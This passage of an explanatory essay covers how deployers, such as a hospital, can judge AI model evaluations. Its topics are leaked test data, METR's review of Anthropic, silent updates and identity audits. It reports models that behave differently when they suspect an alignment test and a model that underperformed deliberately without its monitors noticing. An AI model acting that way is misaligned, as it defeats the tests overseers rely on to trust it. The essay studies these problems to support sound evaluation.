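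Test questions may also have leaked into the training data, and an outsider can't search a secret training set for them. Suppose a model can answer 80% of questions it hasn't seen, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions on a test from its training data. It will score 86% (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80%). OpenAI guards against a similar problem in one of its tests of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Half the prompts in that test came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data.

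Some people would drop the term "in-distribution" for these models. They argue that the training data are so broad that almost any request resembles something in them and so would count as in-distribution. A subject that makes up one ten-millionth of 10 trillion tokens still has a million tokens, roughly eight or ten books. Developers then train the model further by rewarding good answers, so its behaviour depends on much more than the documents it was first trained on.

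The newest models also do well on problems meant to be unfamiliar. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles designed so that memorised answers won't help. If a model can solve problems unlike anything in its training data, a problem's unfamiliarity no longer means that the model will fail.

On this view, regulators should approve specific uses of a model rather than the model itself. For example, they might approve "drafting Slovenian discharge letters for a doctor to check", based on tests on such letters. Medical device law already works much like this, and the AI Act applies its high-risk duties to uses such as credit scoring. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's request for tests tied to a device's intended use is consistent with this approach.

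The main reply is that a model's accuracy still depends on its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues analysed facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model with only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This is because when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess those. Later training can teach it to answer "I don't know", and a search tool can find the answer, but neither puts the missing fact into the model.

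In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on letter-shifting puzzles. The models solved familiar kinds of puzzle almost perfectly but nearly always failed on new combinations of the same operations. Commercial models are far larger and are trained on far more data, so they may fail much less abruptly.

The vendors' documents from 2026 also support the reply. Anthropic warns about languages and Google about uneven knowledge, and both warnings describe accuracy that varies by subject. OpenAI says that it generates artificial examples for domains and languages where training data are scarce, and that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of their work. It would have little reason to pay for this if the mix of training data no longer mattered.

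Both sides are partly right. "In-distribution" is a poor yes-or-no label for a general-purpose model, but the amount of relevant training data still helps predict where the model will make mistakes. Approving a specific use restores an operating envelope that the hospital can check, using the letters it has tested as the reference sample. With information about the training data, the hospital would know where to test hardest, for instance on letters about rare diseases or drugs sold only in Slovenia.

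A vendor that hosts its model can also see part of both the cases used to build and test the model and the cases customers bring to it, which the maker of a heart monitor usually can't. Every request passes through the vendor's computers. In its EU summary, OpenAI says it may train on conversations from individuals using products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings. It also used real conversations to build some of its tests. In principle, OpenAI could tell a customer how the customer's requests compare with the cases behind a published score.

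Contracts and privacy law may prevent that for a hospital's records. The vendor also usually sees only the requests, because a doctor who spots a wrong dose will correct it in the hospital's own system. Hosting therefore gives the vendor the inputs from Q but few of the outcomes it would need to measure accuracy.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Some claims in system cards are about the company more than the model. In its September card, Anthropic wrote that the new model's ability to speed up the company's own AI research was "in line with current trends". It rated the risk from automated research as low and reported that METR's outside testing was consistent with this rating.

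METR later had access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

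METR's September and November findings don't necessarily conflict. An outside evaluator can test what one model can do, but it needs internal records to study how fast a company's research is moving.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could also help other developers speed up. That is a good reason if the evidence describes research methods, and a company that worries about a race to build powerful AI should take it seriously. But Anthropic would also have commercial reasons to keep such methods from its competitors. Readers can't tell how much each motive counted, and they have to rely on METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

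In the 5.2 card, published on 9 November, Anthropic decided that the model hadn't triggered the relevant risk category. Mowshowitz, who gives METR's estimate as about 1.9 times and possibly up to 3, objected to that decision. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed from current models.

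In this case, an outsider with internal data reached a more worrying conclusion than the company had published, and someone who read only the company's documents would have been unlikely to reach it. This is a single case, and it is not evidence of how well Claude drafts letters.

### When a model suspects a test

AI models may behave better when they think they are being tested. In alignment evaluations, testers often put a model in an invented situation, such as one where it could finish a task by ignoring a restriction, and check what it does. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

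Suspicion can make a test unrepresentative even if the situation is realistic. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The figures in this example are invented, except for the 96%:

| | Cases where it suspects a test | Cases where it doesn't | Rules broken overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In testing | 96% | 4% | 1.4% |
| In real use | 10% | 90% | 9.1% |

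The test correctly measures the rate under test conditions, but the rate in real use is more than six times as high. The two rates would be equal if the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, so it is important to know how much suspicion changes its behaviour.

Anthropic measured part of this in the 5.2 system card, using tools that read a model's internal activity to score transcripts of its behavioural tests from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. This measure is stricter than the institute's, which counted cases where the model only considered whether it was being tested. cheema objects that the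 card gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

One way to find out is to compare the cases where the model was suspicious with those where it wasn't. If it was suspicious in 96% of 1,000 test cases, only 40 are left for comparison. In the example above, the model would break a rule in about four of those, too few for a precise estimate. The 40 might also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being simpler.

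A model should be less likely to recognise a test built from real tasks. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. GPT-6 Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably better evidence of how the model behaves when OpenAI's engineers use it than of how it would behave in a hospital. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limit of its alignment tests, and acknowledges that seeing no failures doesn't prove a model reliable in every setting.

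The problem is probably less serious for discharge letters. There is no obvious reason why classifying a patient's notes as real would make a model summarise them less accurately. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing, but mainly in tests where OpenAI had told it to try to evade them. The risk grows when a hospital lets a model take actions such as changing records or sending messages, because those actions can break rules.

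A silent trial on live cases helps here too, because real cases contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones. It works less well for a model that takes actions, because the hospital would have to replace its real systems with imitations, which the model might detect.

### When the model changes after the test

A local test applies only to the model and settings that the deployer tested. If the vendor then changes the model without notice, the hospital's 300 error-free letters are evidence only about the old version. The new version may be better overall but worse at Slovenian drug names. *Silent Updates* found that outsiders generally can't rule out such a change.

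The answers users get can change even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says that Claude Opus 4.8 answers some of the requests sent to Fable 5, in under 5% of sessions on average. In July, after Fable 5 returned from a suspension under US export controls, some users said it had got worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the developer paddo (2026), reports that an outside benchmarker established within a day that the model hadn't changed and that a safety filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

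An average rerouting rate of 5% can hide large differences between customers. Suppose the main model is right 95% of the time and the fallback 85%. A customer with 5% of its requests rerouted gets 94.5% accuracy, while an infectious disease laboratory whose questions trigger the biology filter 40% of the time gets 91%. The laboratory could discover this by testing with its own questions, but not from tests of the main model without the filter.

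Anthropic now publishes some of this information. Its results table for version 5.1, paddo notes, lists Fable and Mythos side by side. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. Deployers need this kind of figure because it describes the product they will use.

Anthropic had been less open about other safeguards, which in June limited how well Fable 5 could help people develop frontier language models. According to a passage from the first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted on the technology forum Hacker News, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". A customer doing such work could have tested a deliberately weakened model without knowing it. Anthropic revised its account of the safeguards two days after release, according to the card's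 changelog.

### Checking which model is answering

Some deployers buy access to a model through a reseller, which could save money by secretly supplying a cheaper one. Researchers have developed identity checks to detect this, in which an auditor sends the same questions to the genuine model and to the reseller's service and looks for differences in the answers.

These checks can lead to false accusations against honest companies. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing methods on a coding service that was running the model it claimed, Qwen3.5-27B. The service ran in nine legitimate configurations, for example with different instructions or with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Every method gave a false positive in at least one configuration, and three did so in every audit when reasoning was off.

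CertClaim starts from a list of the configurations the company is authorised to use. The auditor runs coding tasks on the genuine model in each configuration, recording how it works on them and how it answers some separate questions. The auditor then does the same with the service, and accepts the claim only if a single configuration explains all the evidence. Without this condition, a dishonest company could use different configurations to explain away different pieces of evidence.

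When the researchers used their own evidence and compared the Qwen service only with its default configuration, 68.6% of audits led to false accusations. Comparing it with all nine configurations cut this to 1.4%. Across tests of eight claimed models, CertClaim's average AUROC for telling substitutes from honest services was above 0.99, while the existing methods averaged below 0.77. These results come from CertClaim's inventors, some of whom work at StepFun, a Chinese AI developer.

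A service can pass an identity check and still behave quite differently from the one the hospital tested. Lu and colleagues measured how far different changes moved the service's behaviour, relative to its normal variation. Three authorised configuration changes moved it by 4.6 to 13.5 units, while three altered versions of the model, including a compressed one and one stripped of its tendency to refuse requests, moved it by only 1.7 to 3.1. The hospital therefore needs the vendor to keep both the model and the configuration unchanged.

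For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, the auditor has to get the genuine answers from the vendor's own service. Comparing a reseller's answers with these can expose a dishonest reseller, but it can't expose a change by the vendor, because the vendor's answers would change too. A hospital might detect such a change by saving answers when it runs its local test and comparing later ones with them.

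More simply, the hospital could keep 100 sets of notes and have the model redraft the letters from them every week. If a new model would get a dose or diagnosis wrong in 3% of such letters, the hospital has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). The wording will vary from week to week even if the model hasn't changed, so staff should compare the facts in the letters, not the sentences.
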